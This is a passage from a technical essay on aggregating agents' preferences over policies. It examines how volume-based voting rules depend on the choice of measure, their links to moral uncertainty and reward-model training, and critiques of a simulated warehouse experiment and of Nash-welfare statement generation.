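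Chooi and colleagues also had a language model write new common-ground statements. For the general population of personas, these did fairly well even when the model was given only the topic, with a mean critical ε of 0.0103 on abortion. When all the voters were conservative personas, the figure rose to 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 of a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the 20 sampled voters reduced it to 0.1065, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.0013. The model's statements evidently reflected assumptions about their audience. All the voters were simulated, so the experiment can't show how real groups would judge the statements.

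Many alternatives can have a critical ε of 0, and Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest Borda score. In the three-action example, this rule selects about (0.333, 0.425, 0.242) and its rotations. Agent 3's volume rank for this policy is ⅓, the lowest the core allows, and the other two agents' ranks are 0.59. Its Borda score is 1.508, compared with 1.5 for the uniform policy and 1.625 for the unrestricted Borda winner.

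## How the outcome depends on the choice of measure

Volume Borda, approval voting, quantile fairness and the proportional veto core all depend on how much of the polytope an agent ranks below a policy. The agent's preferences determine which policies those are, but their total size also depends on a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of policies. Alamdari and colleagues use volume in the occupancy polytope. The agents' preferences don't require this choice, and other measures give different ranks.

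### Duplicating an action

Using volume as the measure avoids one problem with duplicates, because listing the same policy twice doesn't change the polytope. But listing the same action twice adds a dimension. For example, the warehouse problem would gain a dimension if the model treated driving to the same warehouse in either of two identical vans as two separate actions.

Suppose we split action B in the three-action example into two identical actions, B₁ and B₂. A policy is now (a, b₁, b₂, c), and the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. With b = b₁ + b₂, returns still depend only on a, b and c, but the average b of a random policy rises from ⅓ to ½.

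The policy that gives A, B and C a third each still has a return of ½ for every agent. Its volume ranks are now as follows:

- Agent 1 ranks a policy lower when a < c. By symmetry, this is half the tetrahedron, so the rank is ½.
- Agent 2 ranks a policy lower when b < a. These policies form a corner at A that extends halfway along the edges to B₁ and B₂ and all the way to C. Its share of the volume is ½ · ½ · 1 = ¼, so the rank is ¼.
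- Agent 3 ranks a policy lower when c < b. The policies with c > b form a corner of the same size at C, so the rank is 1 − ¼ = ¾.

The ranks have moved from (½, ½, ½) to (½, ¼, ¾), although the agents have no new outcomes to choose from.

Agent 2 gains from this under the max-quantile rule, which raises the lowest rank as far as possible. Policies that suit agent 2 have become more common, so it needs a higher return to reach a given rank. With k copies of B, its rank for a return of v is

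F₂(v) = 2v^(k+1) − (2v − 1)^(k+1) for v of at least ½

The first term is the corner that the slice would cut off at A if the edge to C were long enough, and the second subtracts the part of this corner that lies beyond C. With k = 2, agent 2 reaches rank ½ at a return of about 0.639. Agent 3's return distribution is the mirror image of agent 2's, so agent 3 reaches it at 0.361, and agent 1 still reaches it at 0.5. The three returns add up to 1.5, so exactly one mixture of A, B and C gives all three agents a rank of ½.

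| Copies of B | Chosen probability of B | Agent 1's return | Agent 2's return | Agent 3's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.5 | 0.639 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.627 | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.108 |

All three agents have a volume rank of ½ in every row, even in the last, where agent 3 gets about a tenth of its maximum return. Whoever writes the list of actions can therefore help an agent by describing its favourite action in more detail.

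Under the volume Borda rule, the same duplication hurts agent 2. Without the copy, three policies tie, including (¾, 0, ¼). With two copies of B, the winner is about (0.79, 0, 0.21), which gives agent 2 a return of 0.10. Agents 1 and 3 both prefer A to B, so extra copies of B add policies that a majority ranks below A. The proportional veto core also changes, because agent 2 can now veto the uniform mixture of A, B and C on its own. It prefers three-quarters of the tetrahedron to this mixture, more than the two-thirds it needs for the veto.

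Merging identical actions before computing volumes would solve this problem only for exact copies. If B₂ gives agent 2 a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, the two actions are no longer identical and would not be merged, so the ranks are almost the same as with an unmerged exact copy. A difference of 0.01 in one reward would then determine whether agent 2's rank for the uniform mixture is ½ or about ¼.

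Another option is to measure volume in the space of returns, where each policy is the point (J₁, J₂, J₃). The achievable points form the same triangle whether or not B has a copy, so all three ranks stay at ½. But an agent's rank for a policy could then change when another agent joined the group or changed its rewards.

### Occupancies or action probabilities

Even with a fixed list of actions, there is more than one natural way to draw a random policy. In the two-state example, the agent's return is the share of time it spends in the first state. Drawing occupancies uniformly gives a return of v the rank F(v) = 2v² for v up to ½, so a return of 0.25 has rank 2 · (0.25)² = 0.125.

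Suppose we instead draw the action probabilities uniformly. Let p be the probability of leaving the first state and q the probability of leaving the second, each between 0 and 1. If the process spends a share s of its time in the first state, exits and entries balance when s · p = (1 − s) · q, which gives

s = q/(p + q)

This is at most ¼ when 4q ≤ p + q, which means q ≤ p/3. In the unit square of possible pairs (p, q), the pairs that meet this condition form a triangle with base 1 and height ⅓. Its area is 1/6, so the rank of the same policy is now about 0.167.

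| Return | Rank under uniform occupancies | Rank under uniform action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.056 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.944 |

Policies that spend at least 99% of their time in the second state are about 25 times as common under the second measure. A policy does this whenever q is much smaller than p, but such policies occupy only a tiny corner of the occupancy triangle.

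The measure can also change the chosen policy. Suppose a second agent receives a reward of 1 for each "go" and 0 for each "stay". Under both measures, the max-quantile policy always leaves the second state at once. If w is the share of time spent there, the first agent's return is 1 − w and the second agent's is 2w. With uniform occupancies, these returns have ranks 1 − 2w² and 1 − (1 − 2w)², which are equal at w ≈ 0.293. With uniform action probabilities, the ranks are equal at w ≈ 0.31. Switching from the first measure to the second therefore raises the second agent's return from 0.59 to 0.62 and lowers the first agent's from 0.71 to 0.69.

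Returns are linear in occupancies, and the 1/e guarantee of quantile fairness relies on this, so other measures may not give the guarantee. In the earlier case of ℓ actions and ℓ agents, each of whom dislikes a different action, suppose only the ℓ deterministic policies count, each with weight 1/ℓ. Every policy gives some action a positive probability, and the agent who dislikes that action prefers all the other deterministic policies, so that agent gives the policy a rank of at most 1/ℓ. With ten actions, the highest q is therefore 0.1, compared with about 0.39 under uniform occupancies.

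The guarantee is a reason to use occupancy volume, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranks are fair. In the duplication example, the max-quantile policy meets the guarantee no matter how many copies of B there are.

### The same problem in moral uncertainty

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they used voting rules to decide what someone should do if unsure which moral theory is correct. They treat each theory as a voter, weighted by the person's degree of belief in it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends the Borda count as the default when theories only rank the options. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

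One of MacAskill and colleagues' main arguments is that becoming more confident in a theory should not lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. The Borda count meets this condition, but Condorcet methods, which choose any option that beats every other by majority, do not. One such method, Simpson–Kramer, selects the option whose largest defeat is smallest. In their example with four options and five theories, it first selects option D. When credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 5/20, the method switches to B, although that theory ranks D above B.

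Duplicate options are a serious problem for the Borda count. In a case that William MacAskill discusses, Sophie can do nothing while a train kills five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person instead, or push a large man onto the track to stop the train. She has 40% credence in a theory that ranks switching first and pushing second, 30% in one that ranks doing nothing first and the other two equally, and 30% in one that ranks doing nothing first and switching second.

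| Scoring | Do nothing | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, one way to switch | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Counting, two ways to switch | 0.6 | 0.5 each | −1.6 |
| Measure of ⅓ for each kind of act | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.3 |

If Sophie can flick the switch either left or right, doing nothing wins under the Borda count, although the direction makes no moral difference.

MacAskill's solution is to replace the number of options with their measure. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he credits the idea to Owen Cotton-Barratt and explains that "drinking tea tomorrow" takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking it with the left hand at 3pm. If switching has a measure of ⅓ and is split into flicking left and flicking right, each gets ⅙, and the scores in the last row of the table stay the same. A measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options.

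This solution works because the two ways of switching share the measure that switching had before. Uniform volume doesn't make this adjustment, so splitting B raised its average probability in a random policy from ⅓ to ½. A measure alone therefore doesn't prevent duplicates from affecting the outcome. Someone must also decide which actions are versions of the same thing and give them a fixed combined weight.

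In *Vive la Différence?*, Christian Tarsney summarises two objections he first published in 2019. The first is that the Borda count is extremely sensitive to irrelevant alternatives. He thinks this sensitivity makes sense only if Borda scores are a rough substitute for hidden information about how much better one option is than another. The second is that it seems extremely difficult to define a measure on options in a principled and general way that doesn't lead to wildly implausible practical conclusions. In particular, the result could depend on morally irrelevant facts about the situation.

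Occupancy volume has this weakness. Suppose the agents in the three-action example see a fair coin toss before each step. The coin affects neither rewards nor the available actions, but the process now has two states, heads and tails, and a policy can act differently in each. A random policy's return is then the average of two independent draws from the old return distribution. This raises the volume rank of a return of ¾ from 7/8 to 23/24. If some agents' rewards depended on the coin and others' did not, their ranks would change by different amounts.

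MacAskill leaves the exact measure open. He mentions several candidates, including the volume of physical states and a person's prior probabilities, but thinks an intuitive sense of an option's size is enough in practice. This is reasonable in Sophie's case, where left and right are easy to recognize as versions of one act. It helps less with the 1,215-dimensional warehouse polytope, because a program needs an exact measure and few people have intuitions about the size of the polytope's regions.

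He also distinguishes a narrow Borda rule, which scores only the options available in a particular decision, from a broad one, which scores all possible options. The broad rule's result does not depend on which options are available, and Tarsney accepts that sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives is a much weaker objection to it. But MacAskill points out that the broad rule can recommend B even if a person has 99% credence in a theory that ranks A above B and 1% in one that ranks B above A. This happens if the first theory ranks the two close together among all possible options and the second ranks them far apart. He says the rule then seems to rely on made-up information about the strength of preferences. Policy aggregation uses the narrow version, because the polytope contains only the policies available in one decision process.

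Tarsney proposes the uncovered set, a Condorcet method based on a strong form of pairwise defeat. It doesn't require a measure, but it can select many options. In a majority cycle over three options, for example, it selects all three. As a Condorcet method, it also fails MacAskill's condition about becoming more confident in a theory.

Reward functions give more information than rankings. They let us compare the gap between two policies with the gap between two others for the same agent, but not one agent's gaps with another's. For moral theories that give the same kind of information, MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda count because it discards this information. They recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance over the options and then adds them up, weighted by the credence in each theory.

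This method also needs a measure when applied to policies, because a variance is an average over policies. In the three-action example, the agents' unweighted returns always add up to 1.5. Under uniform volume, each agent's return has a variance of 1/24, so the agents get equal weight and every policy ties. After we split B, the variance is 1/40 for agent 1 and 11/320 for each of the other two. Equalising the variances then gives agent 1's return about 1.17 times the weight of each of the others, so the rule chooses A, agent 1's favourite.

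Tarsney gives a more extreme example, in which ten theories rank a million options and all place the same 100 at the top. Nine of the theories rank the remaining options in detail, while the tenth ranks them all equally. If we convert the rankings to Borda scores and then equalise the variances, the tenth theory can determine the choice among the top 100 even if it has only 1% of the credence. Volume ranks avoid this problem because a random policy's rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every agent.

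### Rewards learned from sampled responses

A similar measure appears in language model training, although developers may not have chosen it deliberately. They often show people pairs of sampled responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward r(y) to each response y. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that the share of people who prefer y to z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores in an idealised setting, where the true shares are known and each response can receive any reward. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers it to a response drawn from D, the distribution that supplied the responses for comparison. Volume Borda replaces D with the uniform distribution over the polytope.

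The proof is short. At the best fit, changing r(y) slightly must not improve the fit. This requires the model's average predicted win rate for y to equal its actual average win rate, so

Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z drawn from D

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score also has the higher reward.

Suppose the responses are A, B and C, and the three agents from the earlier example judge them. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If all three responses are equally common in D, each has a Borda score of ½ and they get equal rewards. If half the responses are B and a quarter each are A and C, the scores become

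- A: ¼ · ½ + ½ · ⅔ + ¼ · ⅓ = 0.542
- B: ¼ · ⅓ + ½ · ½ + ¼ · ⅔ = 0.5
- C: ¼ · ⅔ + ½ · ⅓ + ¼ · ½ = 0.458

A now has the highest reward only because the model produced B more often. The fitted rewards of A and C differ by only about 0.34, but training can turn this small difference into a large one in probability. In the usual form of training, the optimal policy multiplies a response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training follows the rewards. With β = 10, the ratio of A's probability to C's becomes about 29 times what it was before training.

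Actual reward models score all responses with the same parameters, so they may not reproduce the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues describe examples in which a reward that is a linear function of a response's features scores one response below another, even though everyone prefers the first.

Procaccia and colleagues (2025) proposed a condition for handling near-duplicate responses, called robustness to approximate clones. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same reward, and adding the new one must barely change the rewards of the others. Standard Bradley–Terry training fails this condition. The correction described earlier, which weights each response by the share of the response space closest to it, satisfies the condition if people's preferences change gradually with distance and training penalizes large rewards.

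For example, responses at positions 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Adding a near-copy of the last response at 0.99 leaves the first weight at 0.25 and reduces the second to 0.495. The near-copy and the original share the remaining 0.255, so adding it has little effect. But squaring the original three positions moves them to 0, 0.25 and 1, which changes the weights to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375. The last response now has three times the weight of the first, although the responses and their order are the same.

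As the sample fills the space more densely, the weighted average approaches an average over uniform volume, so the correction leads back to a volume-based Borda count, which still depends on the coordinates. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers no longer have to find every duplicate, but they still have to decide which responses count as similar.

### Using the distribution to protect a minority

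Chooi and colleagues argue that the distribution of alternatives should matter, because it determines how much influence each group deserves. In their example, a language model produces a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. Suppose the voters consider the neutral summaries interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult. A rule that ignores exact duplicates treats the neutral summaries as one candidate, so the insult wins by majority vote. This happens under the Schulze method, which MacAskill prefers for real elections partly because duplicates don't affect it.

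Under the proportional veto core, the rarer the insult is in the distribution, the fewer voters the minority needs to block it. When ε is negligible, the minority needs just over 1% of the voters, because it prefers 99% of the statements to the insult. If the model produced insults half the time, the minority would need more than half the voters.

The distribution doesn't protect the minority under every rule. Suppose 51% of voters prefer the insult. If ties count as half a win, the insult's Borda score is 0.99 · 0.51 + 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.5099. A neutral summary scores 0.99 · 0.5 + 0.01 · 0.49 = 0.4999, so the insult wins under Borda as well. The minority is protected by the combination of this distribution and a rule that gives coalitions a veto.

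Chooi and colleagues also criticise clone-proofness for covering only exact clones, which every voter treats alike, so near-copies can still change a Schulze winner. But their own approach depends heavily on the distribution that statements are drawn from, which they say must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a language model that has not yet been trained on human feedback, because such models seem to be more politically moderate. They also suggest a model fine-tuned for the purpose, or statements written from the viewpoints of randomly chosen voters.

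A uniform distribution is still a choice of measure. Ordinary voting rules in effect weight all candidates equally, and Chooi and colleagues describe uniform weighting as the counterpart for a continuum, but they also show how it can fail. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. The two alternatives that anyone likes have measure zero, so a rule that ignores sets of measure zero might choose a number that nobody likes. This exact problem can't arise with policies, because returns change gradually and policies close to an agent's favourite are almost as good for it.

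The weights can also be based on the agents' preferences. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticises the Borda count for its sensitivity to near-copies and to alternatives that are worse for everyone. One remedy is to weight each alternative by how often agents rank it first. In the three-action example, A, B and C would each have a weight of ⅓, two copies of B would split B's weight, and all other policies would have a weight of zero. The resulting score depends only on how a policy compares with A, B and C, which makes it so coarse that half the triangle ties for the highest score.

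Chooi and colleagues consider weighting alternatives by the voters' average utility, after scaling each voter's utilities to sum to 1 over all alternatives. A group then needs more members to veto an alternative that the population values highly. If more than half the voters rank an alternative first and it has more than half of the total utility, it is the only alternative in the core when ε is small enough.

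This weighting favours majorities when applied to policies. In the earlier case where nine agents want action A and a tenth wants B, the core under uniform volume chooses A with probability 0.9. If we use returns as utilities, the density at probability a is (9 · 2a + 2(1 − a))/10 = 0.2 + 1.6a, so the policies with a probability of A up to a have a total weight of 0.2a + 0.8a². The core selects the policy where this weight reaches 0.9, which chooses A with probability of about 0.943. The nine agents gain because their number now counts both in the size of their coalition and in the measure. The calculation also requires a common scale for the agents' returns, which volume ranks were meant to make unnecessary.

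## The warehouse experiment and the comparison with rescaled rewards

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on one simulated problem, which they adapted from D'Amour and colleagues' attention-allocation environment. They compared volume-based rules with rules that use returns directly. The result depends heavily on whether those returns are rescaled first.

### The simulated warehouses

The problem has six actions and five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in an incident, giving 243 states. Visiting a warehouse makes it normal. Without a visit, a normal warehouse becomes risky with one fixed probability, a risky one has an incident with another, and an incident continues. For each warehouse, both probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 0.8.

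Agent i cares about a list of warehouses and receives only penalties:

R_i(s, a) = −(1 if the inspector visits any warehouse) − (sum of ρ_i · w_j over the listed warehouses j that have an incident and are not being visited)

Each warehouse j has a weight w_j between 100 and 250, and each agent i has a factor ρ_i drawn at random from 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to the number of agents. In a group of ten, an incident at a warehouse with a weight of 100 can therefore carry a penalty of 25 for one agent and 1,000 for another.

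Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules on two kinds of group, generating ten instances of each. In the first, five agents each care about a different warehouse. In the second, ten agents each care about a random subset of the warehouses. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of returns. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest return, then the second lowest, and so on. The other four rules are max-quantile, Borda, and approval voting at α = 0.8 and α = 0.9, with ties broken by the sum of returns.

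To estimate each F_i, they drew 500,000 random policies and fitted a generalised logistic curve to the agent's returns. This took up to two hours per instance with 20 parallel processes, and each rule then ran in under ten minutes.

### Results on two measures

Every policy was scored on the agents' rescaled returns, where 0 is the return from an agent's worst policy and 1 the return from its best. The Gini index is the average absolute difference between two agents' returns, divided by twice the mean return, so 0 means that all agents have equal returns. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, and higher is better. The table gives means and standard errors.

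| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 ± 0.030 | 0.221 ± 0.072 | 0.213 ± 0.021 | 0.466 ± 0.058 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 ± 0.009 | 0.050 ± 0.017 | 0.202 ± 0.018 | 0.574 ± 0.047 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.123 ± 0.005 | 0.519 ± 0.005 | 0.135 ± 0.004 | 0.674 ± 0.020 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 ± 0.006 | 0.529 ± 0.005 | 0.126 ± 0.003 | 0.675 ± 0.021 |
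| Borda | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 0.103 ± 0.008 | 0.680 ± 0.026 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 ± 0.002 | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 0.063 ± 0.007 | 0.647 ± 0.023 |

All four volume-based rules beat both baselines on both measures. Alamdari and colleagues describe the utilitarian rule as almost ignoring one agent. But with five agents, ignoring one and treating the other four equally would give a Gini index of only 0.2. The rule's reported index of 0.439 means that returns were very unequal among the other four too.

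Max-quantile and Borda are nearly indistinguishable with five agents. With ten, max-quantile is clearly more equal, but its Nash welfare is the lowest of the four volume-based rules. The difference in Nash welfare is only slightly larger than the standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Borda's equality may also be partly due to the convex method, which leaves out policies below any agent's peak.

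### What the baselines show

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the original rewards, including the random factor ρ_i, but the scores exclude it. Suppose an incident lowers agent 1's reward by 25 points and agent 2's by 1,250. Under the utilitarian rule, preventing one incident at agent 2's warehouse then justifies up to 50 at agent 1's. Under the egalitarian rule, the two agents are equally well off when agent 1's warehouse has an incident half the time and agent 2's has one 1% of the time. Their rescaled returns are then about 0.5 and 0.99.

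The baselines therefore did badly largely because of how the test was built. The test does confirm that sums of unscaled rewards mislead when the units are arbitrary. If ρ_i instead measured real differences in harm, protecting agent 2 more would be reasonable, and the rescaled scores would be the wrong standard.

A fairer comparison would give the baselines the same rescaled returns. Two of the results can be worked out without running the experiment. By definition, a rule that maximises the product of rescaled returns has the highest possible Nash welfare in every instance, so it would at least match every entry in both Nash columns.

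With five agents, maximising the lowest rescaled return would give a Gini index of 0. If one agent were better off than the rest, the inspector could raise the lowest return by moving some visits from that agent's warehouse to those of the worst-off agents. The five return distributions also differ little, because only the probabilities of deterioration and the small cost of visits distinguish them, so max-quantile is almost the same rule as maximising the lowest rescaled return. Its low Gini index is therefore not evidence that volume is needed.

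Alamdari and colleagues do not specify whether the tie-break in approval voting adds original or rescaled returns. The tie-break has more influence when the threshold is lower, which may be why α = 0.8 produced more inequality than α = 0.9.

### Returns lower than a simple rotation

The size of the returns is harder to explain than their ranking. Suppose the inspector visits the five warehouses in a fixed rotation. A warehouse is normal on the first day after a visit and can't have an incident before the third. The chance of an incident is at most 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 on the third day and at most 0.64 · (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.896 on the fourth. On the fifth day the inspector returns, so there is no penalty.

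An agent who cares about one warehouse is therefore penalised on at most (0.64 + 0.896)/5 = 31% of days in the long run, compared with every day if nobody ever visited. Allowing for the cost of visits, the rotation gives each of the five agents a rescaled return of at least about 0.67. The figure is about 0.77 if both probabilities are 0.65, the middle of their range. The rotation depends on the date, but its long-run shares of time satisfy the constraints of the occupancy polytope, so policies that depend only on the current state can match its returns or come arbitrarily close.

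With five agents, the best Nash welfare in the table is 0.536 and the Gini index is near 0.02, so no agent in a typical instance can have a return much above 0.6. The rotation would be better for all five. Even visiting a random warehouse each day gives about 0.58 at the middle probabilities.

Errors in the fitted curves can't account for this, because max-quantile is supposed to return a Pareto optimal policy whatever the shape of F. Heavy discounting could lower the achievable returns if the warehouse starts with incidents everywhere, but Alamdari and colleagues specify neither a discount factor nor a starting state. If the returns are long-run averages, their figures do not fit their description of the problem. The ranking of the rules may still hold, but the reported levels are doubtful.

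### How the random policies were drawn

Estimating volume rank requires policies drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope. Alamdari and colleagues write only that they sampled "random policies" and computed each agent's expected return, which they call a standard task. Drawing uniformly from a polytope of 1,215 dimensions requires a specialised random walk, but drawing random action probabilities for each state is easy. If they drew action probabilities, they estimated ranks under a measure other than volume.

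This would matter little with five agents, because their return distributions are similar under either measure. It could matter more with ten agents, because returns are spread differently for an agent who cares about one warehouse than for an agent who cares about four.

### Two rules that need no volume

Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave it an axiomatic basis in 1999. Affine changes to an agent's rewards don't affect the result, and the only computation it needs beyond adding unscaled rewards is finding each agent's best and worst policy.

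The Nash rule instead maximises the product of the rescaled returns. Multiplying an agent's returns by a constant doesn't change which policy has the largest product, so the rule needs only a zero point for each agent, here the return from its worst policy. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. That sum is concave on the polytope, so the problem is tractable even for large polytopes.

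In the three-action example, the rescaled returns add up to 1.5 for every policy, so relative utilitarianism ranks all policies equally. The Nash rule maximizes the product of the returns, which is largest when they are equal because their sum is fixed. It therefore picks the uniform policy, which gives each agent ½, for a product of ⅛. Volume Borda instead picks (¼, ¾, 0) or one of its rotations, whose returns have a product of ⅝ · ¾ · ⅛, or about 0.059.

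The Nash rule also gives groups influence in proportion to their size. If nine agents want action A and a tenth wants B, the product is a⁹(1 − a), where a is the probability of A. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 9/a = 1/(1 − a), so a = 0.9. The proportional veto core selects the same policy, while relative utilitarianism chooses A with probability 1.

This proportionality holds more generally. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, use a standard result that the Nash rule produces an outcome in the ex-ante core. A coalition of k out of n agents blocks a policy π if there is another policy π′ such that

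(k/n) · J_i(π′) ≥ J_i(π) for every member i

with strict inequality for at least one. In effect, the coalition controls a fraction k/n of the probability and assumes it gets nothing from the rest.

The proof is short and carries over to the occupancy polytope, because the polytope is convex and returns are linear in occupancies. Let π maximise the product. Moving slightly from π towards any other policy π′ changes the sum of the logarithms at the rate

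J_1(π′)/J_1(π) + … + J_n(π′)/J_n(π) − n

Since π is the maximum, this can't be positive, so the ratios add up to at most n. If k agents could block π, each of their ratios would be at least n/k and one would be larger, so their ratios alone would add up to more than n.

A single agent can block any policy that gives it less than 1/n of its best return. In the three-action example, agent 3 blocks (¼, ¾, 0) because it gets ⅛, which is less than a third of its maximum of 1. Two agents could block the uniform policy only if some policy gave both of them at least ¾, but the most any policy can give two agents is ⅔ each.

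### What volume rank adds and what it costs

Volume rank and the rescaled return both depend only on how an agent ranks policies, so independence from the scale of rewards is not a reason to prefer volume rank. A policy π has a rescaled return of v for an agent when the agent is indifferent between π and a mixture that gives weight v to its best policy and 1 − v to its worst. Agent 1 is indifferent between B and an equal mixture of A and C, so B has a rescaled return of ½ for Agent 1, whatever units its rewards are measured in.

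Rescaling gives the same weight to every agent's distance from worst to best, while volume rank gives the same weight to equal shares of the polytope's volume. Both approaches compare preferences across agents in a way that doesn't follow from the preferences themselves.

However large the group, some policy always has a volume rank of at least 1/e with every agent. Rescaled returns have no such guarantee. If ten agents each want a different one of ten actions, no policy can give all of them a rescaled return above 0.1. Picking each action with equal probability gives every agent 0.1, a tenth of what it could have had. That policy still has a volume rank of 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61, with each agent, so everyone does better than under most policies. Which measure matters depends on whether a random policy is a sensible point of comparison.

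Rescaling has its clearest advantage when actions are duplicated. Splitting action B into several identical actions leaves every agent's best and worst return unchanged, so the sum and product rules give the same outcomes as before. Under max-quantile, ten copies of B raised B's probability from 0.333 to 0.856.

Rescaling also has a weakness, because one very bad option can move an agent's zero point. Suppose we add an action D to the three-action example, with rewards of −9 for agent 1 and ½ for each of the others. C is at least as good as D for everyone and better for two agents, so there is no reason to use D. But agent 1's rescaled returns from A, B, C and D are now 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, so its preferences among the first three look weak.

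| Rule | Choice without D | Choice with D | Agent 1's original return with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | all policies tie | C | 0 |
| Nash | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | about (0, 0.03, 0.97) | 0.01 |
| Max-quantile | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0, ⅓, ⅔) | 0.17 |

In the table, each triple gives the probabilities of A, B and C, and every rule gives D zero probability. Volume offers only partial protection here. Agent 1's rank for C rises to about 0.85, because most mixtures that include D are worse for agent 1 than C. Max-quantile then prioritizes agents 2 and 3 and gives each a return of ⅔.

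The approaches also differ in how much computation they require. For ten agents in the warehouse problem, relative utilitarianism requires 20 linear programs to find each agent's best and worst returns and one more to choose the policy. The Nash rule replaces the last linear program with a concave maximisation. Neither requires random policies, a fitted curve or a decision about how to measure the polytope.

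### Presenting several policies

Choosing between the sum, the product and the minimum is a value judgement. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* leaves that choice to the decision-maker, but reduces the options to a short list of policies. For every power p from −∞ to 1, the list must contain a policy that achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible p-mean. Here α is an approximation factor, not an approval threshold.

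The algorithm starts at p = −ln N/ln(1/α) for N agents, which is about −21.9 for ten agents and α = 0.9. At that power, the p-mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the policy with the highest p-mean also achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible minimum. The algorithm then looks for a larger p up to which this policy is still good enough, adds the best policy for that p to the list, and repeats until p reaches 1. The search is efficient because p-means never decrease as p rises, so a policy whose value at one power is at least α times the best value at a higher power is good enough at every power between them.

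The length of the list grows at most in proportion to ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. In a public health example with α = 0.6, the algorithm needed only three policies, which distributed the benefits differently across age and education groups. According to the paper, in tests on three domains, small lists also came close to the optimum for every p.

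The bound assumes that all rewards are positive. Rescaled rewards can include zeros, as in the three-action example, and then κ is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Adding a constant to every reward makes the bound usable again but changes how the p-means rank policies. The method therefore helps choose between welfare functions but still needs a meaningful zero for each agent's rewards.

### Nash welfare over generated text

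Blair and Larson apply the Nash rule to writing a joint statement for people who disagree. The state is the text written so far, and each action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). Each agent is represented by a language model prompted with the agent's opinion. The agent's utility for a complete statement is the probability that this model generates it.

The method lists all possible statements up to a given length and finds the probability distribution over them that maximises the product of the agents' expected utilities. It then converts the distribution into a policy. The probability of each next token is the total probability of the statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all statements that begin with the text so far. This policy reproduces the distribution exactly, so its outcome is in the ex-ante core.

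Blair and Larson checked this on a small artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps, or 81 statements. For every coalition, they used a linear program to find the largest factor by which all members could multiply their utilities with their share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the coalition can block. The factor for the Nash policy stayed at 1 however polarised the agents were. A uniform policy and one that maximised the sum of utilities both became easier to block as polarisation increased. The theorem already guarantees the result for the Nash policy, so the test confirms that the implementation works.

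Listing every statement is impossible for ordinary text, since 50 tokens with two choices each already allow about 10¹⁵ statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens from a shorter list, but they prove that the loss in Nash welfare then has no fixed limit. Suppose one statement gives two agents a utility of 1 each and all the others give both agents 0.01. If the block structure excludes the first statement, the highest product of their utilities falls from 1 to 0.0001. The core guarantee still holds, but only among the statements that remain.

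The choice of utility also matters, because using a statement's probability as its utility favors shorter statements. If an agent's model gives each token a probability of ½, a statement of 10 tokens has a utility of about 0.001 and one of 20 tokens about 0.000001. The agent then appears to value the shorter statement about a thousand times as much, although its model gives both the same probability per token. This problem did not arise in the artificial test because all its statements had the same length.

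When a single statement is needed, Blair and Larson instead maximise the utility of the least satisfied agent. They measure this utility by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that the agent's model gives to each token, so lower perplexity is better. The test used three topics from the Habermas machine's dataset and three runs per method.

| Method | Mean perplexity for the least satisfied agent |
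|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial statements | 2.87 |
| Search four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas machine statements | 15.69 |

A perplexity of 2.87 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 35%, and 15.69 to about 6%. The two search methods use Llama 3.1 8B to optimise the quantity measured in the table, and the same model computes the scores. Blair and Larson say the original Habermas machine statements may have scored poorly because they came from a different model.

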